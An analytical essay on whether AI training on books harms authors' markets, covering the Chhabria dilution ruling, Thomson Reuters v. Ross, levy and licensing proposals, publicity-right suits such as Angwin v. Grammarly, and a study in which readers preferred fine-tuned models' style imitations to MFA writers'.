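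This gives the novelist less protection than it may seem to. She has no claim against the people who write romances with the model. If the developer never copied her books, she has no claim against it either, however many sales she loses. A company that bought licences from half the country's romance writers could flood the other half's market without owing them anything. Dilution helps her put a price on the copying of her own books, but that price may have little to do with the income she lost.

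### Which books stand to lose

Chhabria expected only some authors to suffer. He thought a well-known biography such as Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose some. He expected gardening guides and news to be vulnerable because readers want accurate information and care less about who provides it. Memoirs were harder to judge, since people read them because of who wrote them. He thought the typical romance or spy novel was vulnerable but *The Catcher in the Rye* was safe.

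Chhabria seems to base these guesses on the ideas that readers who look for a particular author will not accept a substitute, and that novels depend on many creative choices readers care about, including tone, plot, characters and writing style. The plaintiffs had offered evidence that Meta trained Llama to emulate certain writers, and he gave it no weight under the first factor because nobody owns a style. Under the fourth factor, however, a model's ability to imitate a style that readers love would remove one of his reasons for thinking novels safer than news.

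In a footnote, he wrote that training a model to produce works that compete with the ones it learned from could be less transformative than training a general-purpose model. He did not discuss fine-tuning on a single novelist's complete works, which may be the closest example of such training.

His guesses pose a problem for the New York case, because its best-known plaintiffs, such as John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin, are authors whom readers look for by name. On his account, they have little to fear from dilution. The writers with most to fear are less likely to have lawyers. The proposed class of book authors could include many of them, but Kang notes that the court has not yet certified it.

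The incentive argument also covers harms that the statute does not. Chhabria worried that AI-generated books could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. If she has published nothing yet, no developer has copied her work, and section 107 tells judges to consider the market for the copied work. Dilution may harm readers most by discouraging writers like her, but no plaintiff can claim for that harm.

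### Why Meta won

The authors had not pleaded dilution in their complaint or raised it in their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books in the short period examined. In reply, the authors pointed to a few paragraphs of an expert report about AI-generated books flooding Amazon.

Chhabria found that those paragraphs did not establish that Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books. They also did not show that the books competed with Silverman's memoir or with a study of domestic violence by another plaintiff, Rachel Louise Snyder, or how many sales were lost to any such competition. The plaintiffs had offered nothing on how the threat would compare if developers could not copy their books.

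The authors answered that a judge could infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), where a website lent out complete digital copies of publishers' books. Chhabria refused, because the court in Hachette had only to infer that people might take a free copy of a book instead of paying for it. To infer dilution, he would have had to suppose that people would use Llama to write books, that readers would buy them instead of the plaintiffs' books, and that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. He admitted that ruling for Meta might be "in significant tension with reality", but said he had to decide on the evidence the parties gave him.

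The ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and Chhabria accepted that the dilution theory could fail in some cases. He thought a nonprofit that trained a model for medical research might win despite some dilution, as might a developer sued by authors whose books face no real competition from machines.

### The Copyright Office's draft

The U.S. Copyright Office had reached a similar position seven weeks earlier, in a draft report on training released on 9 May 2025, though Chhabria did not cite it. The Office noted that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market and does not limit this to effects from infringing copies. It argued that the speed and scale at which models generate content could dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data. For example, it said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably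 buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model was trained on.

The Office went further than Chhabria on style. It accepted that copyright does not protect style as such, but it said that a model's imitation of a creator's style can damage that creator's market even when no output is substantially similar to any one work, and that copying the works for training makes the imitation possible. This harm differs from the harm done by large numbers of romances in general, because books in one novelist's manner appeal to her readers in particular, and the model can write them partly because the developer copied her novels. If the theory ever succeeds for a single author, it seems most likely to do so in a case of this kind of imitation.

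Critics can fairly reply that the Office was indirectly giving authors a claim to their style. In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the Office had declined to recommend a direct right in style. But the two positions are compatible, because under the draft an author still could not stop anybody from writing in her manner. The imitations would only be evidence in a dispute over the copying of her books.

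The draft, which still had no final version in September 2026, has little formal weight. Judge Stein may follow its reasoning if he finds it persuasive, as he might follow a law review article.

### The argument in New York

The New York plaintiffs have made the dilution argument that the authors suing Meta left out. Kang reports that at least 44 of the 56 friend-of-the-court briefs discuss it. The Association of American Publishers told Judge Stein that its members risk losing sales and visibility to AI-generated books built on their own works. Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that better models would make writers of genre fiction more afraid of being replaced on Amazon. That prediction may matter to a judge as evidence of what someone at the company expected, but it doesn't show that readers have switched to AI-generated books.

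The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs want Judge Stein to reject fair use without a trial. Under Chhabria's approach, that is much harder than defeating OpenAI's motion. He wrote that if the authors suing Meta had presented any evidence of dilution a jury could have relied on, he would have had to send the matter to a jury. To win without a trial, those authors would have needed much stronger evidence. The New York plaintiffs no longer have the displacement study that Judge Stein struck out in October.

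The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners from individual photographers to large publishers, relies less on dilution than on lost licence fees, the harm that Chhabria rejected as circular. It argues that a market for training licences plainly exists, citing agreements such as Amazon's with the *New York Times* and Universal Music's with Stability AI. Most of its examples involve news, music or pictures. The exception is a deal by Princeton University Press, a scholarly publisher whose books differ greatly from commercial fiction.

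The Alliance has stronger precedent for its claim on lost licence fees in New York than it would have had in California. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees against an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles, because publishers already sold licences for such copying. In Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006), the same court refused to count lost fees when a publisher reproduced concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, because that use was transformative. The Alliance cites Texaco but not Bill Graham Archives. Its claim on fees therefore depends heavily on its separate argument that AI training is not transformative at all, and both Alsup and Chhabria found that it was.

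### A rival that learned from headnotes

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Advocates for authors welcomed the result, but the harm in that case was simpler than dilution.

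Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service on which lawyers search for court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each decision. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that could answer lawyers' questions in plain language. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court decisions, graded by how well they answered it. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The finished search engine replied with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and did not show users the memos or headnotes.

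Ross priced its product in line with Westlaw and advertised against it, and some law firms switched to Ross. The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". They held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for a highly similar purpose. At the hearing, Ross had conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

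The harm here was direct substitution. A law firm that subscribed to Ross could cancel Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters could identify the customer it had lost. In dilution, an enormous number of new books together reduce the earnings of thousands of authors, though none of those books replaces any particular novel. A romance writer whose royalties fall by a fifth cannot tell which generated romances took her readers, or whether those readers switched to television instead.

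The ruling still helps the authors in one way, because it weakens the claim that training is always lawful when the outputs are. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* records that Ross presented its case to the court as one about training a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs", and Ross lost. So a developer can fail on fair use even if its product never shows the public any of the copied expression. Ross had also cited the Justice Department's statement in support, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not help.

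Developers can answer that Ross copied from a company to take that company's customers, while a general-purpose chatbot drafts emails and writes code. Sag made this point about the trial judge's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), and thought the distinction might help generative AI companies. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan argues that the case should worry those companies.

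The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's engine created no new text, so they did not have to decide whether large numbers of new works can count as harm, or whether a model with thousands of uses shares a purpose with the novels it learned from. The decision doesn't bind Judge Stein, who sits in a different circuit. It would probably matter most to a company that fine-tuned a model on one thriller writer's books and sold the output to his readers, because that company would be much like Ross.

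### "It has never counted before"

OpenAI's supporters say that no court before 2025 counted harm from works that do not infringe. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) states the objection in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement". Their opponents allege that the developer infringed by copying, not that competition is infringement.

Chhabria had two replies to the objection about precedent, one of them about volume. In a typical fair use case the judge compares an old work with a single new one, and a novel that is similar without infringing might cost the original a handful of sales, which courts could ignore. Earlier cases about digital tools were no more like Meta's, since a search engine can at most lead people to the originals. He accused Meta of applying old concepts "robotically" to a technology that can produce millions of competing works.

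His other reply is that Sega v. Accolade, which Meta relied on, was different because Accolade's competing games gained nothing from Sega's creative expression. A model learns from the choice and order of an author's words, which are expression. This is the better reply because it explains why lawful competition might count in one case and not in another, but it depends on how much an author's expression contributes to what the model later writes.

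The hardest precedent for this view in New York is Google Books, which counts only sales lost because the copy gave readers a protected part of the book. A reader who finds a date in a Google snippet and doesn't buy the biography has taken a fact that nobody owns. A reader who buys a generated romance hasn't obviously taken any protected expression from the novelist either. The authors' best response is that the Second Circuit was discussing what readers took from search results and had no reason to consider new books that a machine wrote with the help of the old ones. The distinction is fair, but Judge Stein would be extending the law if he adopted it.

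### Is the theory circular?

The theory can also look circular. A lost sale counts against the developer only if the author had some claim to that sale. She has no claim to the sales of other people's lawful novels, unless perhaps the training behind those novels was unlawful, which is what the judge is trying to decide.

Unlike the argument from lost licence fees, the dilution argument does not assume its own conclusion. An author loses the training fee by definition whenever a developer trains without paying, so a judge learns nothing from that loss. Dilution concerns sales of her own book, which may or may not fall. In Kadrey the plaintiffs could not show that their sales had fallen or would fall, and they lost.

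Disagreement remains over whether copyright should count sales lost to novels that don't infringe. Chhabria relied on the incentive to write, which competing books reduce whether or not they infringe. On its own, that reasoning would also cover ordinary competition, since every successful thriller slightly discourages other thriller writers. To exclude it, the theory must also require that the competing books exist, or sell, because the developer copied the author's work.

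That is why Chhabria insisted on a comparison with a model built without copyrighted books. If such a model could write romances that sell just as well, the novelist's claim would fail, however many of them were on sale. The comparison also has to cover copyrighted books in general, because a single novel contributes almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of words, and a developer could always say that leaving it out would have changed nothing. Chhabria avoided this problem by comparing a world with such training to one without it. The Supreme Court's instruction in Campbell to consider "widespread" conduct supports his approach.

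## The view that the harm is real but copyright is the wrong law

Even if Judge Stein accepts the dilution argument, it will not help a romance novelist whose books no developer copied. Several law professors, most of them European, accept that writers like her may lose income but deny that copyright is the right remedy. Some would charge AI companies a levy, while others would give writers more control over the use of their names. Writers' organisations have turned to labels and contracts, which require no change to copyright law.

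### Harm to one writer and harm to all of them

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, shares only part of this view, because he isn't convinced that the harm is real. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in October in support of neither party, Sag (2026) told Judge Stein that training is highly transformative and that individual rights are "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms" that people call dilution. In a law review article two years earlier, Sag (2024) acknowledged that AI may disadvantage authors and artists as a class, though not uniformly. He said this would not affect fair use.

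Copyright's damages rules show the poor fit most clearly. A copyright covers one work, and a plaintiff who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work. Suppose generated books cut every romance writer's sales by a fifth. A veteran with thirty little-read titles in the training set could collect thirty awards, while a newcomer with one book would collect only one, even though she lost the same share of her income.

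Sag also objects to judges using fair use to decide whether a technology is good for society. He wrote in 2024 that a judge who tried would have to weigh new creativity and cheaper education against misinformation, unemployment and even the risk that AI destroys humanity. He asked whether the visual artists' case against Stability AI and Midjourney should depend on whether image generators create more jobs than they destroy. He would rather courts protect only what copyright is meant to protect, which is an author's control over the communication of original expression to the public.

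Sag allows one exception to this rule, which he calls indirect expressive substitution. It occurs when a company systematically extracts valuable material that is not protected by copyright from a set of related works, then offers it as a substitute for the originals in a way likely to destroy the incentive to produce them. He has websites in mind. For example, a service might read a restaurant guide every morning and use its findings to answer diners' questions, without publishing any of the guide's sentences, until nobody visits the guide and it stops sending out reviewers. Sag thought a court could well find this unfair, especially if the company had broken through a paywall or ignored the site's instructions to automated visitors.

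Indirect expressive substitution requires the competing product to deliver what the company took from particular sources, but dilution does not. Under Chhabria's theory, a generated romance can count against the developer even if nothing in it, protected or unprotected, came from the plaintiff's novels. Chhabria uses "indirect substitution", a name he took from Sag's article, for this wider harm.

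Sag himself had doubts about the idea. He wrote that it blurs the line between copyright and unfair competition, the body of law against dishonest trading. He quoted Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a publisher reuse the listings in another company's phone book and called such freedom "the essence of copyright". By 2026 he was telling Judge Stein that the harm may count "in appropriate circumstances".

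For fiction, the most likely circumstance is a model fine-tuned on one novelist's complete works and sold to her readers. Sag had already said in 2024 that models fine-tuned on a small number of copyrighted works might not qualify as non-expressive. In his September post on the Justice Department's filing, he imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced new stories with Rowling's characters and plots. He thought it artificial to say that those stories reveal nothing about the copying behind them. That example involves protected expression, so it is an easier case than a model that imitates only a novelist's style.

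The weak point in Sag's definition is the phrase "a set of related works". One guide's reviews are such a set, and one novelist's thrillers surely are too. If all the thrillers in print also count, a court applying the definition would end up recognizing dilution after all. Sag's remark about harm to authors as a class suggests that he would not go nearly that far, but his definition sets no limit.

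He also treats OpenAI's use of pirate libraries as market harm, whereas Alsup treated it as a separate use. He argues that authors cannot charge for transformative uses but can charge for access to a copy, and that a commercial developer who skips that payment undercuts them. The loss is the price of a copy, regardless of how well the model later writes.

A more basic problem for Sag is that American writers may have no other law to use. His 2024 article notes that federal judges had already dismissed unfair competition claims by the artists suing Stability AI and by the authors suing Meta, largely because the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. So a novelist who accepts that her complaint is really about unfair competition may be unable to bring it unless legislatures write a new law. This helps explain why creators had filed more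 than 90 copyright suits against AI companies by April 2026 (Noti-Victor and Tang, *The Secret Weapon Against AI Dominance*, 2026).

### Levies on output

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has worked out what such a law might look like. *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben, 2023) starts from the prospect that machines will replace writers, musicians and artists and take part of their market. He proposes an output levy, a charge on AI systems or what they produce. The money would be shared among human creators, whether or not anyone had infringed a copyright.

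Companies would pay a lump sum for offering systems whose output can replace human work. Collecting societies, which already gather royalties on behalf of many authors, would put the money into social and cultural funds for writers and artists. According to a Jotwell review of the proposal, every company that offers such a system in the EU would pay, wherever it had trained the model, so European developers would not be at a disadvantage. Senftleben justifies the charge with an old idea called the paying public domain, under which people who exploit works that nobody owns help support living authors. The idea fits style well because nobody owns style either.

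Senftleben has since given individual writers a larger role. At a Munich conference in November 2025, he described the levy as a kind of basic income (Senftleben, 2025). A writer who thought she could do better could opt out and sell a licence herself, using the standard payment as a benchmark.

In the same talk he called Chhabria's reasoning on dilution incorrect. He was applying the three-step test, an international rule that limits the exceptions countries may make to copyright. Among other things, it forbids exceptions that conflict with a work's normal exploitation. He argued that if a machine's output takes only ideas or style, it takes nothing that copyright covers, so it does not conflict with the work's normal exploitation. He can therefore accept the free-imitation side's main legal claim and still want the companies to pay.

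Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, proposes a similar levy. He would charge companies that run AI services as well as those that provide them, according to heise online's *AI companies should pay a levy to the press and creatives*. Drexl thinks the companies should be able to accept the levy, because good models depend on human writing. He would also pay creators whose works no developer ever used, because they too face competition from AI, according to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*. Journalism would have a separate fund, modelled on the German broadcasting fee, and voters would choose each year which publishers received it. Publishers would have to spend a minimum share of their costs on paying journalists, so those that replaced their journalists with chatbots would no longer qualify.

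Sag argues that licensing can handle millions of rights, as the American society ASCAP does for songs, but not the billions of texts in a training set. Drexl's levy would avoid this problem because nobody would need to find out whose texts were in the set.

The best objection to a levy is that the payment isn't tied to any particular loss. People use the same ChatGPT subscription to write emails, computer code and romances. A levy on all of the company's revenue would make programmers support novelists, while a levy on fiction alone would require somebody to sort the conversations. Dividing the money by past sales, the obvious formula, would send most of it to best-selling authors such as John Grisham and very little to the writers whom generated books are most likely to displace. A fund for bursaries and pensions could favour poorer writers, but a committee would then have to decide who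 counts as a writer, as in any system of arts grants. However the money is divided, the generated books would stay on sale, so a novelist might be paid and still have no readers.

### Payment for training

Other proposals would pay for the copying but not for the competition. Pasquale and Sun (2024), writing in the *Virginia Law Review Online*, would let authors have their works removed from a developer's database and would charge AI providers a levy, paid to the owners of works used without a licence. Geiger (2025), in *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, would give authors a statutory right to payment but no right to refuse.

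An Indian government committee has proposed a plan along these lines. The committee, appointed in April 2025 by the department that oversees copyright, rejected both a free exception for AI training and a system of voluntary licences, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). It proposed a mandatory blanket licence, under which copyright holders could not refuse to let developers train on their works but would have a right to be paid. Developers would owe royalties only once they had commercialised the tool, according to Informist's *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright-protected works* (2025). The royalties would depend on revenue and also cover past training, and a central body called CRCAT would collect them, according to *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, a note by the law firm BananaIP.

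Linking royalties to revenue answers part of the Justice Department's complaint that only the largest companies could afford to pay, since a start-up with no income would owe nothing. The main objection in India is to how the royalties would be set and distributed. The Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), a think tank's response to the government, argues that no official body can work out the right price without a market, and that the money may never reach creators. It cites India's welfare boards, which collected 5,200 crore rupees (52 billion) for one labour fund without paying it out. The plan was still a proposal in May, when Scaria (2026) criticised it in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*

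Europe has made no more progress. In a resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament called for fair payment for the use of creative work in AI training, but it rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The Commission has called for evidence on the trouble authors and publishers have controlling and licensing their works for AI. Senftleben's and Drexl's levies remain academic proposals.

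Paying authors for the use of their books in training matches the harm from imitation less closely than a levy on output does. The payment depends on a book being in the dataset, so a tax manual earns its author as much as a novel of the same length unless the formula treats them differently. Payment for training does have one practical advantage, because developers know, or could be made to record, what they copied, while nobody can say as confidently which human books a generated one replaced.

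### The name on the product

In 1985 an advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial, but her agent refused. The agency already had a licence for the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. In Midler v. Ford (1988) the Ninth Circuit held that an advertiser who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product has taken something that belongs to the singer. Tom Waits, who refused to do commercials, won more than $2 million from Frito-Lay on the same principle after the company advertised corn chips using a singer who had performed Waits's songs for years to imitate him. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of the award in 1992.

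These cases rest on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness or, in some states, voice. They are the closest American courts have come to protecting a manner of performing, but they are hard to extend to prose because they concerned the sound of a particular person. In Waits v. Frito-Lay, Waits's own lawyer agreed in his closing argument that the law did not protect style. The imitations were also advertisements that misled listeners about who was singing, whereas someone who buys a novel in Hemingway's style with another name on the cover knows that Hemingway didn't write it. US courts also give novels far more First Amendment protection than they give advertisements.

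The old law does work against machines when a company uses them to imitate an identifiable person. Judge Paul Oetken let two voice actors go ahead with claims under New York's identity statute against a company that sold AI clones of their voices (Oetken, in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025)). The actors had also sold recordings online with explicit limits on their use, and the judge found that those exchanges could amount to enforceable contracts, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Novelists are in a weaker position, since a developer who downloads a book from a pirate library has not agreed to any terms.

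The nearest case for writers concerns Grammarly, the writing software. Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* describes Expert Review, which Grammarly launched in August 2025. For $12 a month, it gave users machine-written comments on their drafts under the names of real people, including Stephen King, the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson and dozens of working journalists. Grammarly called the comments "inspired" by these people, some of whom were dead, and seems to have asked none of them for permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

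On 11 March 2026 the investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in the Southern District of New York on behalf of everyone whose name it had used. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of misappropriating the identities of hundreds of journalists, authors and editors. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) says she learned from another journalist's reporting that she was one of them. In an article quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, she wrote that for once nobody needed a new law, because New York's law is a century old and at least 25 states have similar ones. After the criticism, Superhuman withdrew the feature that used the names in order to redesign it.

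Angwin's case looks strong because Superhuman put real people's names on a product it charged for. A company could easily avoid a similar suit by leaving the names out. If Grammarly had presented the same advice from the same model as comments from "a veteran investigative editor", she would have had nothing to sue over. The sections of New York law she relies on protect only living people.

Identity law is more useful against books that carry a writer's name without permission. In 2023 the publishing commentator Jane Friedman found several apparently machine-generated books on Amazon that falsely listed her as the author. Amazon at first asked whether she had trademarked her name, and removed the books after she complained publicly. A novelist in her position needs only a quick way to remove a false name, not a legal right to her style.

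In 2023 Adobe, which sells image software and its own image generator, asked Congress for a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right. An artist could sue anyone who intentionally used AI to impersonate her style or likeness for commercial gain, and could collect a preset sum without proving how much she had lost. Someone whose work resembled hers by accident, or who had never heard of her, would owe nothing.

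Intent is usually hard to prove, but people who use AI to imitate an author often type the author's name into the prompt, which helps to prove it. This makes Adobe's rule more workable for AI imitation than it would be for imitation by people alone. The rule would also make a pastiche unlawful if it was written with a chatbot but lawful if a person wrote it unaided, even if readers could not tell the two apart. It places liability on the people who use AI tools and not on the companies that make them, which include Adobe.

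In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office took artists' worries seriously but declined to recommend a right in style, pointing to the idea/expression distinction and to existing laws against passing off one's work as somebody else's. It instead recommended a federal law against realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. Such a law would help a novelist whose voice is cloned for an audiobook, but not one whose prose is imitated.

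### Labels and contracts

Labelling books as human-written or machine-written does not require anyone to decide who owns what. In January 2025 the Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark that writers can put on books whose text they wrote themselves, allowing for minor help with things like spelling. Amazon has required people who upload books to its self-publishing service to declare AI-generated text since September 2023, but when it introduced the rule it did not show the answers to shoppers. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of machine-written text only if it is published to inform the public about matters of public interest and no person has taken editorial responsibility for it, so novels are not covered.

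None of these schemes makes imitators pay writers. They are meant to help readers who want human work find it and pay for it. The obvious objection is that sellers can lie. A seller of generated romances has every reason to call them human, and detection software makes too many mistakes to prove otherwise. A voluntary mark for human books lets honest writers identify their work without relying on that software, but dishonest sellers can claim the mark too. Neither label is quite true for the many novelists who draft with a model and revise heavily.

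Screenwriters have done better by bargaining. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from treating AI-written text as source material. That classification could have reduced the credit and pay of the person hired to rewrite the text. Studios also may not require writers to use AI, and must disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI.

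Novelists cannot easily get a union contract like the screenwriters'. Most are independent contractors, and US competition law treats independent contractors who agree on their prices as a cartel. Each can negotiate clauses with their publisher, such as the Authors Guild's model clause against licensing a book for AI training without the author's consent. Even if novelists had a union contract, it would bind only the companies that signed it. Screenwriters' most likely imitators are the studios that employ them, but a novelist's imitator may be a stranger with a self-publishing account.

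### A romance in nobody's manner

The hardest case for all these proposals is a generated romance that imitates no particular author. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a story about a widowed innkeeper and a retired hockey player, names no author in the prompt, and sells the result for 99 cents under an invented name. Thousands of others do much the same every month.

Identity law does not apply, because the seller used nobody's name or voice. The right Adobe proposed would fail because the seller impersonated nobody. Sag's indirect substitution argument would probably fail too, unless a court treated the whole genre as a set of related works. Collective bargaining does not affect a seller who employs no writers.

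An output levy does apply, because the chatbot's owner pays it regardless of what the story resembles. Under Drexl's version, the money can go to romance writers whose books no developer ever copied. Payment for training would go only to writers whose books are in the dataset, and they would receive the same amount if nobody had asked the chatbot for a romance. The proposals aimed most precisely at imitation would therefore most help famous writers, whom Chhabria thought safest from dilution. The writers he thought most exposed would depend on a share of a general fund.

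Labels would also apply, if the seller were honest or the shop enforced them. Their effect would depend on how much the buyer of a 99-cent romance cares who wrote it, and Nancy Drew readers were content for decades with books credited to an invented author, Carolyn Keene.

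## Whether readers accept a machine's imitation in place of the writer

All the arguments about scale depend on readers accepting machine-written books. If the imitations are poor, few readers will choose them over the writer's own books, even though a million people can produce them for almost nothing.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most direct test of this question. Jane Ginsburg is a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, and her co-authors study computing and information. They have revised the paper several times, and the sample sizes and results changed between versions. The latest version is dated 17 November 2026.

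### Fifty authors and their imitators

Five doctoral students in English literature helped the researchers choose 50 admired authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Stephen King. For each author, the researchers prepared 20 sample passages, a description of their style, and a summary of what happens in another passage. In the Annie Ernaux summary, for example, a girl's father attacks her mother one Sunday after lunch. The task was to write up to 450 words recounting the summarized events in the author's style.

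The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. They earned $75 per excerpt and could take as long as they liked. Three of them imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

In a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as e-books. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passage that the test was based on. The copy for Haruki Murakami was trained on 22 books and the one for Tony Tulathimutte on only two.

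Readers then saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. Some judged which was better written. Others also saw the author's original passage and judged which excerpt came closer to its style and voice. The readers were the same 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices.

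### What the odds ratios mean

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing a text are the chance that a reader picks it divided by the chance that the reader doesn't. If readers pick the machine's excerpt 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the human excerpt's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio above 1 means that readers pick the machine's excerpt more often than the human's.

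Odds ratios can make a preference sound stronger than it is. Here, a ratio of 8 means that roughly three out of four readers chose the machine's text, not eight for every one who chose the person's. The paper gives the shares for fine-tuning, and those for prompting can be estimated from its odds ratios.

| Machine's method | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
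| Prompting | MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 | about 29% |
| Prompting | MFA-trained | Quality | 0.13 | about 27% |
| Prompting | General | Style | 1.06 | about 51% |
| Prompting | General | Quality | 1.82 | about 57% |
| Fine-tuning | MFA-trained | Style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuning | MFA-trained | Quality | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | General | Style | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | General | Quality | 5.42 | 70% |

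Trained readers clearly preferred the human excerpts to those a model produced from prompts. General readers had no clear preference on style and tended to prefer the model's excerpts on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's excerpts on both style and quality, though the trained readers' preference on quality was modest.

General readers favored the machine's writing overall, but their tastes differed widely. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they scored about 0.1 on the prompted pairs, compared with 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality for the trained readers.

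Fine-tuning seems to have worked mainly by removing habits that trained readers dislike in machine prose. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones as machine-written. Trained readers chose prompted excerpts less often when Pangram rated them more machine-like. In UMSI's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, lists over-explained emotions and stock metaphors among the habits that put these readers off.

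The fine-tuned models' excerpts beat the human ones on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. But the researchers paired only one excerpt from each model with three human ones, so one unusually good or bad passage could decide an author's result. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward constructions in the models' excerpts.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, ranging from $25 to $276 depending on how much the author had written. At the rates in the study, an MFA writer would charge $25,000 for the same length. Most of the $81 is the one-off cost of fine-tuning. Generating the text costs about $3, and another 100,000 words would cost the same. The estimate covers only raw text and leaves out the work of planning and editing it into a novel.

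### What the readers were not choosing between

Readers in this experiment compared a machine's imitation of Atwood with a student's. Nobody asked them to choose between the machine's imitation and Atwood's own writing. When they saw her own passage, it was given as the standard for judging the two imitations.

The result is strong evidence that a fine-tuned model writes better short pastiche than a gifted person who is new to imitation, but weaker evidence that readers would accept the pastiche in place of the author's own work. Most of the human imitators presumably hoped to write in their own voices, and a professional ghostwriter with years of practice in one series might have done better.

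The researchers conclude that their findings count against Judge Chhabria's guess that well-known authors have little to fear from generated books. The findings weaken his assumption that a machine would struggle to imitate their style, but not his point that readers look for such authors by name, because the readers in the study saw no names.

The study also gave both human and machine imitators a summary of events to follow, so readers judged how well the imitators wrote up those events. Inventing the events is a large part of a novelist's work, and for many thriller readers it is the main part.

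*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) covers the same writing task and pairs of excerpts as this experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in their support a blind quiz that the *New York Times* published in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine's passages. That is close to general readers' 57% preference for the prompted models on quality in the experiment.

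### From 450 words to a whole book

Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 newly published books for *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, a study of how to evaluate long stories. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or some 90,000 words. A 450-word excerpt is half a percent of that length. It can show a voice, but not whether a subplot is resolved or whether details about a character stay consistent throughout the book.

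Dhillon said in January 2026 that he was fairly confident the result on voice would carry over to longer work, and that keeping a whole book coherent was the bigger challenge. He expected that, in practice, a person would edit and redirect the model scene by scene. His group is now studying long-form prose.

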